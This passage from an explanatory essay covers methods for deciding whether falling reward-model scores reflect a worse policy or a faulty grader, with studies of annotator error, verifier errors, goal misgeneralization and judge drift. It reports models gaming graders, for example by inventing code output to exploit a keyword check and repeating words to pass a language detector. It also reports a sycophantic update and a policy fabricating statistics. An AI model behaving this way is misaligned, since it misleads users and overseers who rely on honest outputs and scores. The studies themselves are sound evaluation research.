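- Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. They did not specifically report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style.

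OpenAI gave more weight to the positive user results than to the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been restraining sycophancy. Its A/B tests also included user ratings. If users favour agreeable answers, that bias could affect both training and testing, so a good test result was weak evidence that the new reward was sound.

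OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before release and will block a release over behavioural concerns even when user tests look good. This one case does not show that expert impressions are generally more reliable than user tests. To show that, we would need to know how often testers had similar doubts about updates that proved harmless.

### Giving annotators better help

Experts with more time can check sources and run more tests. The reference answers in the question-answering experiment came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit. Developers can estimate the ordinary annotators' error by applying the same procedure to a random subset of spot-checked responses.

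AI tools can help, but some introduce their own mistakes into the labels. Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker that was right 87.7% of the time. People trusted it too much when they saw its explanations, confidence and verdicts, but not when they saw only search results and quotations. The researchers accepted the AI's verdict when it was confident and had people judge the other 280 sentences using the search results and quotations, which brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. That figure may be slightly too high, because they chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences. The benefit of the evidence also disappeared as people gained practice.

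In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found a similar danger on 3,957 questions with reference answers, covering subjects such as deception, bias and unsafe actions. Without help, the majority answer of three people was right 62.5% of the time. Some people saw up to three candidate answers from an AI model. For others, an AI model had divided the task into parts, often with answers already filled in.

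| Form of help | Accuracy on all questions, without → with help | Accuracy on questions the AI got wrong, without → with help |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% |
| Divided task | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected far fewer of the AI's errors. The comparison was observational, so differences between the groups may explain part of this. If such help makes annotators repeat an error that the reward model also makes, a spot check will miss it.

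### Measuring the annotators' error rates

A developer can estimate annotators' error rates by including responses whose correct labels are already known among those they label. Suppose 60% of a policy's responses are good, and annotators approve 90% of good responses and 30% of bad ones. They will approve 66% overall. If the developer knows both error rates, the Rogan-Gladen formula recovers the true 60%.

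The developer must measure annotators' error rates, like a reward model's, on the policy under test. Suppose training leaves the share of good responses at 60% but raises the share of bad responses that annotators approve from 30% to 48%, about the same rise as in the programming experiment. Annotators now approve 73% of all responses. Correcting that figure with the old error rates gives an estimate of 72% good responses, so the policy appears to have improved by 12 percentage points although its quality has not changed.

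This takes many checkable responses, and error rates on mathematics or code may not apply to advice or essays.

### Repeated labels and written reasons

Collecting several labels for each response helps identify the ones that need an expert. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), an expert relabelled 120 items from a study of anti-immigrant speech on TikTok without seeing the crowd's labels. The expert agreed with 96.3% of unanimous labels but only 71.8% of majority labels when the crowd was split. Sending the expert only the 39 split items would have found 11 of the 14 disagreements. The crowd had been unanimous on the other three, so a developer should also send the expert a random sample of unanimously labelled items.

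A plausible written reason for a choice is not proof of a considered judgment. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI responses and explain their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page secretly showed the rejected response as the chosen one. People failed to report the swap in 91% of these cases, and many praised details of the response they had rejected. This doesn't show that their original choices were wrong.

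Reasons are more useful when someone else can check them. An annotator can quote the passage that supports an answer or name the test that a program fails. In the question-answering experiment, one evaluator said that statistics in the argument were convincing. The policy had invented those statistics, and a second reader could have discovered this by looking for them in the passage.

### When informed people disagree

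Annotators sometimes disagree without any of them being mistaken. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets in which several people had compared each pair of responses. Annotators disagreed substantively about 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. More than 75% of these disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear request. Errors in the responses contributed to only 14% of the disagreements in one dataset and 24% in the other. Standard reward models still favoured one response about as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed.

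Annotators should therefore be able to say that more than one answer is reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares forcing annotators to choose one label with letting them mark every reasonable label. Suppose 20% of annotators think a comment is clearly toxic, 50% think it clearly isn't, and 30% think either label is reasonable. If all annotators must choose one label, anywhere from 20% to 50% could call the comment toxic, depending on how the last group chooses.

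Allowing for more than one reasonable label per response can change which automatic judge looks best. In a test on toxicity, the judge selected by a common validation method performed 34% worse than the one selected this way. For a spot check, the developer can put responses with multiple reasonable labels in a separate category and report their share, because the reward model has no single correct score to match on them unless the developer first decides whose preferences count.

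### When no annotator can judge the output

Sometimes neither people nor AI judges can identify the right answer. Shi and colleagues found that the unassisted human majority and the AI model Sonnet were both wrong on 22% of questions. On another 28%, only one of them was right, but it was hard to tell which. Across 260 combinations of datasets, models and confidence measures, even with the best selection rule for each, combining human and AI answers was on average 0.3 points less accurate than using the better source alone.

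Reference answers revealed these failures, but a long scientific argument or a large program may not have one. Annotators can still check some things, such as whether a cited source exists or a program passes certain tests, but the output may pass every check and still be wrong.

A developer who can bound the annotators' average error can still bound the reward model's. If scores exceed labels by 0.05 on average, and the annotators' average error is no more than 0.2 in either direction, the reward model's average error is between −0.15 and 0.25. Without such a bound, the spot check measures only how closely the reward model's scores match the annotators' labels.

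## Mistaking reward-model errors for policy misbehaviour

Suppose people who can judge a policy's outputs label a sample of them, and the reward model flags every output that it scores below a threshold and passes the rest. Each output in the sample then has two verdicts, one from the people and one from the reward model, so four combinations are possible.

| Reward model | Informed people | What this indicates about the policy |
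|---|---|---|
| Pass | Good | The policy did what people wanted. |
| Flag | Bad | The policy failed, through a wrong goal or a lack of competence. |
| Flag | Good | The policy did well, and the reward model underrated it. |
| Pass | Bad | The policy failed, possibly by doing exactly what the reward model rewards. |

These readings apply when the question is what people want, not what the reward model rewards.

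A good response that the reward model flags can easily look like misbehaviour. Suppose an update leads the cooking assistant to answer tax questions with a table of figures instead of a paragraph. The tables are correct, but the reward model's training data contained few tables, and it scores them low. A chart of average scores would look the same if the update had made the answers worse. If the reward model underrates most tables, the low scores are evidence of a flaw in the reward model rather than in the policy.

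When the reward model gives a bad response a high score, the policy's behaviour is a real problem, but the policy may have learned exactly what its training rewarded. If a reward model that favours confident detail has taught an assistant to invent tax deductions, the developer has to correct the reward model before retraining the policy. If the developer never trained the policy against this reward model, the reward model only failed to detect the bad behaviour, which has another cause.

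### Failures that the reward model passes

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses how such failures spread during training when a grader either accepts or rejects each response. Let p be the share of responses that the grader accepts and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The share of correct responses is then p(1 − q). If p rises from 50% to 60% while q rises from 10% to 30%, the average reward rises by 10 percentage points, but the share of correct responses falls from 45% to 42%.

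They also prove that nobody can detect these errors from the training record alone, even if it includes every prompt, response, verdict and parameter. The proof compares a case in which every accepted response is correct with one in which some are wrong. The grader gives the same verdicts in both cases, so training proceeds in the same way and leaves the same record. Any alarm calculated from that record would therefore go off equally often in both. The proof assumes that the grader accepts every correct response and that the record contains no other information about correctness. A person can supply that information by checking some of the accepted responses.

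### Goal misgeneralization in CoinRun

A policy can also fail even when its training reward was correct. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The game's program gives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels where it was in a random place. The agents still ran skilfully to the right-hand end, usually ignoring the coin.

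In the training levels, "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward, so the agents could not learn from the reward which goal the researchers intended. The agents stayed competent but pursued an unintended goal, which is called goal misgeneralization. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Even without this change, the agents missed the coin somewhat less often than they would have if they couldn't see it, so they had not learned to ignore it completely.

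It is clear that the agents were at fault because each step of the argument is secure:

1. The training reward was correct, because the program rewarded only the coin.
2. The test reward was also correct, so a reward of zero meant that the agent had not reached the coin.
3. The agent got past the obstacles to the end of the level, so it was still competent.
4. The agent was therefore pursuing something other than the coin.

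### Replacing the program with a learned reward model

With a learned reward model, step 2 fails because a low score no longer proves that the agent missed the coin. Suppose a developer trains a reward model on people's comparisons of clips from the training levels. In every clip where the agent gets the coin, it also reaches the right-hand wall. The reward model could therefore learn to reward reaching the wall, for the same reason that the agent could learn to go there.

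On the new levels, this reward model would give a low score to an agent that stopped at a coin halfway along and a high score to an agent that ran past the coin to the wall. A developer who trusted the scores would diagnose goal misgeneralization in the first agent, which had learned the intended goal, and find nothing wrong with the second.

Step 1 also becomes uncertain. If the reward model already overrated some behaviour during training, a policy that continues this behaviour on new prompts is doing what training rewarded, so the fault is in the reward rather than goal misgeneralization. To establish goal misgeneralization, a developer needs human labels on outputs from training, to show that the reward was right there, and on the new outputs, to show that the policy fails.

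### A wrong goal or a lack of competence

Once people have confirmed that the policy's outputs are bad, the developer can ask why. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues called it a capability failure when the agent died or got stuck, and goal misgeneralization when it reached the end without the coin.

Their formal definition compares how probable the agent's observed behaviour is, on average, among agents that each optimize some reward and among policies that do not optimize anything. If the reward is low and the behaviour is more probable among the optimizing agents, the policy has misgeneralized its goal. They calculated both probabilities in a small grid world, but this isn't practical for a language model.

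A more practical method is to create situations in which two possible goals require different actions. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it was mostly following colour rather than shape.

A developer could test the assistant in a similar way. Suppose it often gives wrong tax answers when users state a mistaken belief. The developer asks the same questions with no stated belief, then with the opposite belief. If the assistant answers correctly when the user states no belief but otherwise agrees with the user, it has the knowledge and is probably aiming for agreement. If it makes the same mistakes in every version, it more likely lacks the knowledge. Neither result is conclusive, because a stated belief can also cause errors in a policy that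 aims for accuracy.

### Correct answers that automatic graders reject

On mathematics and programming tasks, people can measure how often graders reject good answers in unfamiliar forms, because they can find out which answers are correct. Developers often train policies on these tasks using *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which an automatic checker compares the final answer with a reference answer or runs the policy's code against tests. Most of these checkers are hand-written programs, so their error rates do not apply to learned reward models. But the checkers can make the same kind of mistake, and their designers often assumed that they would not.

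*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected about 226,000 mathematics answers that a widely used checker had rejected. Two language models re-examined each one and agreed that 38.5% of these rejected answers were correct. The researchers read 200 of the answers judged correct and found only one mistake. The most common cause of wrongful rejection was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by differences in formatting and notation, such as an interval written as an inequality.

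*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured how often three rule-based checkers rejected correct answers. The checkers rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and 22% on a harder set of problems. Such a checker may not recognize "180 minutes" as the same answer as "3 hours". Almost every answer the checkers accepted was correct.

The checkers rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models, which could solve problems with more complicated answers. This can make a better policy score lower than a weaker one. Suppose the weaker policy answers 50% of problems correctly and the checker accepts 98% of its correct answers, while the stronger policy answers 60% correctly and the checker accepts 80% of its correct answers. If the checker rejects every wrong answer, the weaker policy scores 49% and the stronger one 48%.

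Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four checkers by rewriting correct answers without changing their mathematical meaning. Any rejection was therefore an error, so the test needed no human or AI labels. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites they were supposed to handle. With one checker's default settings, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, and a full stop after the answer could be enough to cause a rejection.

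Two of the four checkers were the same software with different settings, and they disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. A developer who changed the settings between two evaluations could see scores change greatly even if the policy stayed the same. Another checker allowed an error of 0.01%, so it wrongly accepted every answer that was off by one when the correct number was 10,000 or more.

Learned graders can also reject many correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of grader errors. In one study, the mathematics reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. In another, a grader without reference answers rejected 49.0% of correct answers on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest quarter. If users start asking harder questions, the policy's score from a grader like this will fall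 more than the policy's accuracy.

Language-model judges more often make the opposite mistake of accepting wrong answers. On one set of mathematics problems, a judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones.

Programming tests can reject working code. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) describes an audit of a benchmark in which AI models repair real software. OpenAI examined the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. In one example, the task described one fault, but the tests also required repairs to two others, so models often fixed the described fault and still failed.

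A later benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, has similar problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some have overly strict tests, while others have tests that let incomplete repairs pass.

### How rejected answers affect training

In a common training method, the policy writes several answers to each problem, and training favours the ones that score above the group's average. If the checker rejects every answer, the policy learns nothing from that problem. Early in training, the checker that Xu and colleagues studied rejected every answer to about 50% of problems, while language-model graders rejected every answer to only 35%.

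Xu and colleagues then trained a small language model to re-examine rejected answers during training. Average accuracy on four tests rose from 51.8% to 54.5% for one policy and from 57.2% to 60.0% for another. Most of the gain came from their own benchmark of answers that are hard to check. On the other three tests, some results improved and others got worse.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, introduced errors into a perfect arithmetic checker. When the checker rejected correct answers in a particular format, the policy stopped using that format and reached nearly the same final accuracy as with the perfect checker, but later. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, while an OLMo model learned to repeat English words in a way that got past the language detector. The checker had rewarded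 these changes, but someone who saw only the resulting policies might suspect that they had developed strange goals of their own.

Errors that reward wrong answers did more damage. When the checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the policy stopped improving too early. When it accepted any answer containing "python", the policy learned to write code and invent its output. Gupta and Joshi report accuracies of 64.3% and 0.6% respectively, compared with 85.6% for the perfect checker. Egashira and colleagues explain that accuracy collapses if the rewarded word is common at the start of training and answers containing it are usually worse than average. The overall error rate at that point did not predict the outcome.

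Making a grader accept more correct answers can introduce errors of this kind. When Huang and colleagues added a general language model to re-examine rejected answers, the policy's average accuracy rose from 55.0% to 57.3%. They then trained a model for this task, which was more accurate on a fixed set of answers but easier to exploit. The policy learned to exploit it and reached only 55.6%.

### Testing whether the judge has changed

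A reward model's scores can also change because somebody has changed the reward model. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, studies companies that monitor an AI product with a language-model judge from an outside supplier. The supplier may update the judge without notice, and a fall in scores could then come from the product or the judge. Li's method works as follows:

1. Before monitoring begins, the developer sets aside a fixed set of responses with human labels. In the main experiments there were 200.
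2. After every five live responses, the current judge rescores one of the fixed responses, chosen at random.
3. One running test checks whether the judge's scores for live responses have fallen more than 0.05 below their starting level. It does this separately for each topic and each quality, such as helpfulness.
4. Another running test checks whether the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels on the fixed responses has changed.
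5. A rule compares the times of the two alarms and blames the product, the judge or neither.

Both tests work like a series of bets. For the fixed responses, Li rescales the gap between the judge's score and the human label to g = (score − label + 1)/2, and calls its average at the start g₀. The test begins with a stake of 1. To detect a stricter judge, it multiplies the stake after each rescored response by

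1 + λ(g₀ − g),

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen before the new score is known. If the judge has not changed, this factor averages 1, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. Li runs ten of these bets, for five qualities and two directions of change, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 10%, however often the developer looks at the result.

Suppose g₀ is 0.6, the new judge lowers g to 0.5 on every fixed response, and λ is 1. Each rescored response then multiplies the stake by 1.1, so the stake passes 100 after 49 rescored responses, or about 245 live responses.

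The rule for assigning blame uses a waiting period of W live responses:

- If neither test raises an alarm, the verdict is "none".
- If the fixed responses raise an alarm, the verdict is "judge", unless the live responses raised one more than W responses earlier.
- If the live responses raise an alarm and the fixed responses do not raise one within the next W responses, the verdict is "system", meaning the product.

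Li needed the waiting period because a stricter judge also lowers the scores of live responses, which can set off that alarm first.

The table shows the verdicts when W was 300 and Li made the judge stricter by changing its instructions. Each row covers 60 simulated runs per dataset, and each cell gives the numbers of "none", "system" and "judge" verdicts, in that order.

| What changed | Assistant responses | Summaries |
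|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58 / 0 / 2 | 58 / 0 / 2 |
| The product got worse | 17 / 41 / 2 | 2 / 56 / 2 |
| The judge got stricter | 0 / 3 / 57 | 0 / 0 / 60 |
| Both | 0 / 7 / 53 | 0 / 0 / 60 |

The rule rarely attributed a score change to the product when it came from a change in the judge. When both had changed, the rule was designed to attribute the score change to the judge, because scores from a changed judge can't establish that the product got worse. A "judge" result therefore doesn't rule out that the product got worse too.

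Li also replaced the judge with a newer, more lenient model. The method detected the change in all 60 runs with assistant responses and in 50 of 60 with summaries. It never attributed the change to the product, partly because the test of live responses detects only falling scores, and a lenient judge raises scores.

The method depends on rescoring enough fixed responses. One test with simulated score changes used a waiting period of 50 and only 50 fixed responses, rescoring one after every 20 live responses. In 48 of the 60 runs where only the judge for assistant responses had become stricter, the rule wrongly attributed the change to the product. An ordinary statistical test, repeated after every new score, raised false alarms in 75% of runs where nothing had changed.

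### When an unchanged reward model misjudges a new style

Li's rule identifies whether the policy or the reward model changed, but a reward model can score a new policy wrongly without changing at all. Suppose the assistant switches from paragraphs to tables and its answers stay equally good, but the reward model scores tables 0.15 too low. The fixed responses still contain paragraphs, so the reward model scores them as before and their gap from the human labels stays the same. The scores of live responses fall by 0.15 and raise an alarm, which the rule attributes to the policy.

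A large enough fall in scores makes this mistake almost certain. The fixed responses raise a false alarm in at most 10% of runs, so if the live responses always raise an alarm, the verdict is "system" in at least 90% of runs. Adding more old responses or waiting longer would not help. The policy did change, as the verdict indicates, but the developer would be wrong to conclude that quality fell.

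The opposite mistake is also possible. If the new answers are worse and the reward model overrates them by as much as their quality has dropped, neither test raises an alarm, and the verdict is "none".

Li's method assumes that if an unchanged judge gives lower scores, quality has really fallen. This assumption fails for unfamiliar outputs, and only labels on the new policy's own outputs can test it. The fixed responses are still useful for checking whether the reward model has changed.

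### Checking flagged and unflagged outputs

Fresh labels can also mislead if they cover only part of the policy's output. Suppose a reward model flags 100 of a policy's 1,000 outputs as bad. People check all 100 and confirm 60. They also check a random 100 of the other 900 and find 5 bad ones, which suggests that checking only the flagged outputs would miss about 45 bad ones.

| | Bad | Good | Total |
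|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Not flagged | about 45 | about 855 | 900 |
| Total | about 105 | about 895 | 1,000 |

The reward model flagged 10% of outputs as bad, close to the estimated share of 10.5%, although 40% of its flags were wrong. The two figures are close because the 40 good outputs it flagged nearly offset the about 45 bad ones it missed.

A developer who compared only the two averages would conclude that the reward model was accurate, although it misclassified about 85 of the 1,000 outputs. A developer who checked only the flagged outputs would find that 40 of them were good and might conclude that just 6% of the policy's outputs were bad. Neither would learn that the reward model had flagged only about 57% of the bad outputs.

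Finding 5 bad outputs in a sample of 100 unflagged outputs is compatible with a true share of about 2% to 11% among all unflagged outputs, so the overall share of bad outputs could be from about 8% to 16%.

Suppose an update raises the number of flags from 100 to 150. People again confirm that 60 flagged outputs are bad, and they find 5 bad outputs in a sample of 100 unflagged ones. The estimated number of bad outputs is 60 + 0.05 × 850, or about 103, almost the same as before. The number of good outputs flagged has risen from 40 to 90, so reward-model errors can account for all 50 extra flags. However, the samples of unflagged outputs are too small to rule out a small change in the policy.

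### A procedure for reaching a verdict

1. **Decide what change would matter.** The developer chooses the smallest change in quality that would affect a decision, such as 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. **Check that the reward model is the same.** The developer rescores a fixed set of responses. A reward model with unchanged weights and settings should give nearly identical scores, while a judge from an outside supplier may need a test like Li's. If the scores have changed, the developer rescores both policies' outputs with one version.
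3. **Compare the policies on the same prompts.** If the difference in average score could easily be due to chance, the verdict on the score is "none". The quality may still have changed, with an error in the reward model hiding it, so an important release still needs the next step.
4. **Label new outputs from both policies.** Informed people label random samples of flagged and unflagged outputs without seeing the scores, perhaps with extra samples where an ensemble disagrees.
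5. **Estimate the change in quality and the change in error.** If the scores and labels are on the same scale, the two changes add up to the change in score.
6. **Look for the cause.** If the policy got worse, the developer tests whether it has a wrong goal or lacks competence, and whether its training reward was correct. If the reward model is at fault, the developer can rewrite some responses in the old style without changing their content, as Xin did with mathematics answers. If the scores recover, the style is the blind spot.

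The table applies step 5 to a measured fall in score of 0.15, assuming that changes smaller than 0.03 do not matter. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, and for simplicity the table treats the measured fall as exact.

| Change in human rating | Change in reward-model error | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| −0.17 to −0.13 | −0.02 to +0.02 | Policy |
| −0.02 to +0.02 | −0.17 to −0.13 | Reward model |
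| −0.10 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.05 | Both |
| −0.16 to +0.01 | −0.16 to +0.01 | None |

The score fell by 0.15 in the last row, so something must have changed, but there are too few labels to tell what. Narrowing that row's interval to the width of those in the first two rows would take about 18 times as many labels. The verdict should also be "none" if informed people disagree about which outputs are good, or if nobody can judge them reliably.

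### The cost of blaming the wrong side

If a developer wrongly blames the policy for low scores, users may lose a good update. The developer might also train the policy to avoid correct answers in the new style. The reward model's scores would then rise, which would seem to confirm that the policy was at fault.

A developer who wrongly blames the reward model will release a worse policy. If they also retrain the reward model to give the bad outputs high scores, later policies will learn to produce more such outputs, and the scores will no longer reveal the problem.

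A developer may have to decide whether to release a policy before the evidence is clear. Suppose releasing a worse policy would do 10 units of harm and withholding a good one would do 2. If P is the probability that the policy got worse, the expected harm is 10P from releasing it and 2(1 − P) from withholding it. Withholding does less expected harm whenever P is above one in six. The developer can therefore delay the release while the verdict is still "none", and should record the delay as a precaution, not as evidence that the policy misbehaved.
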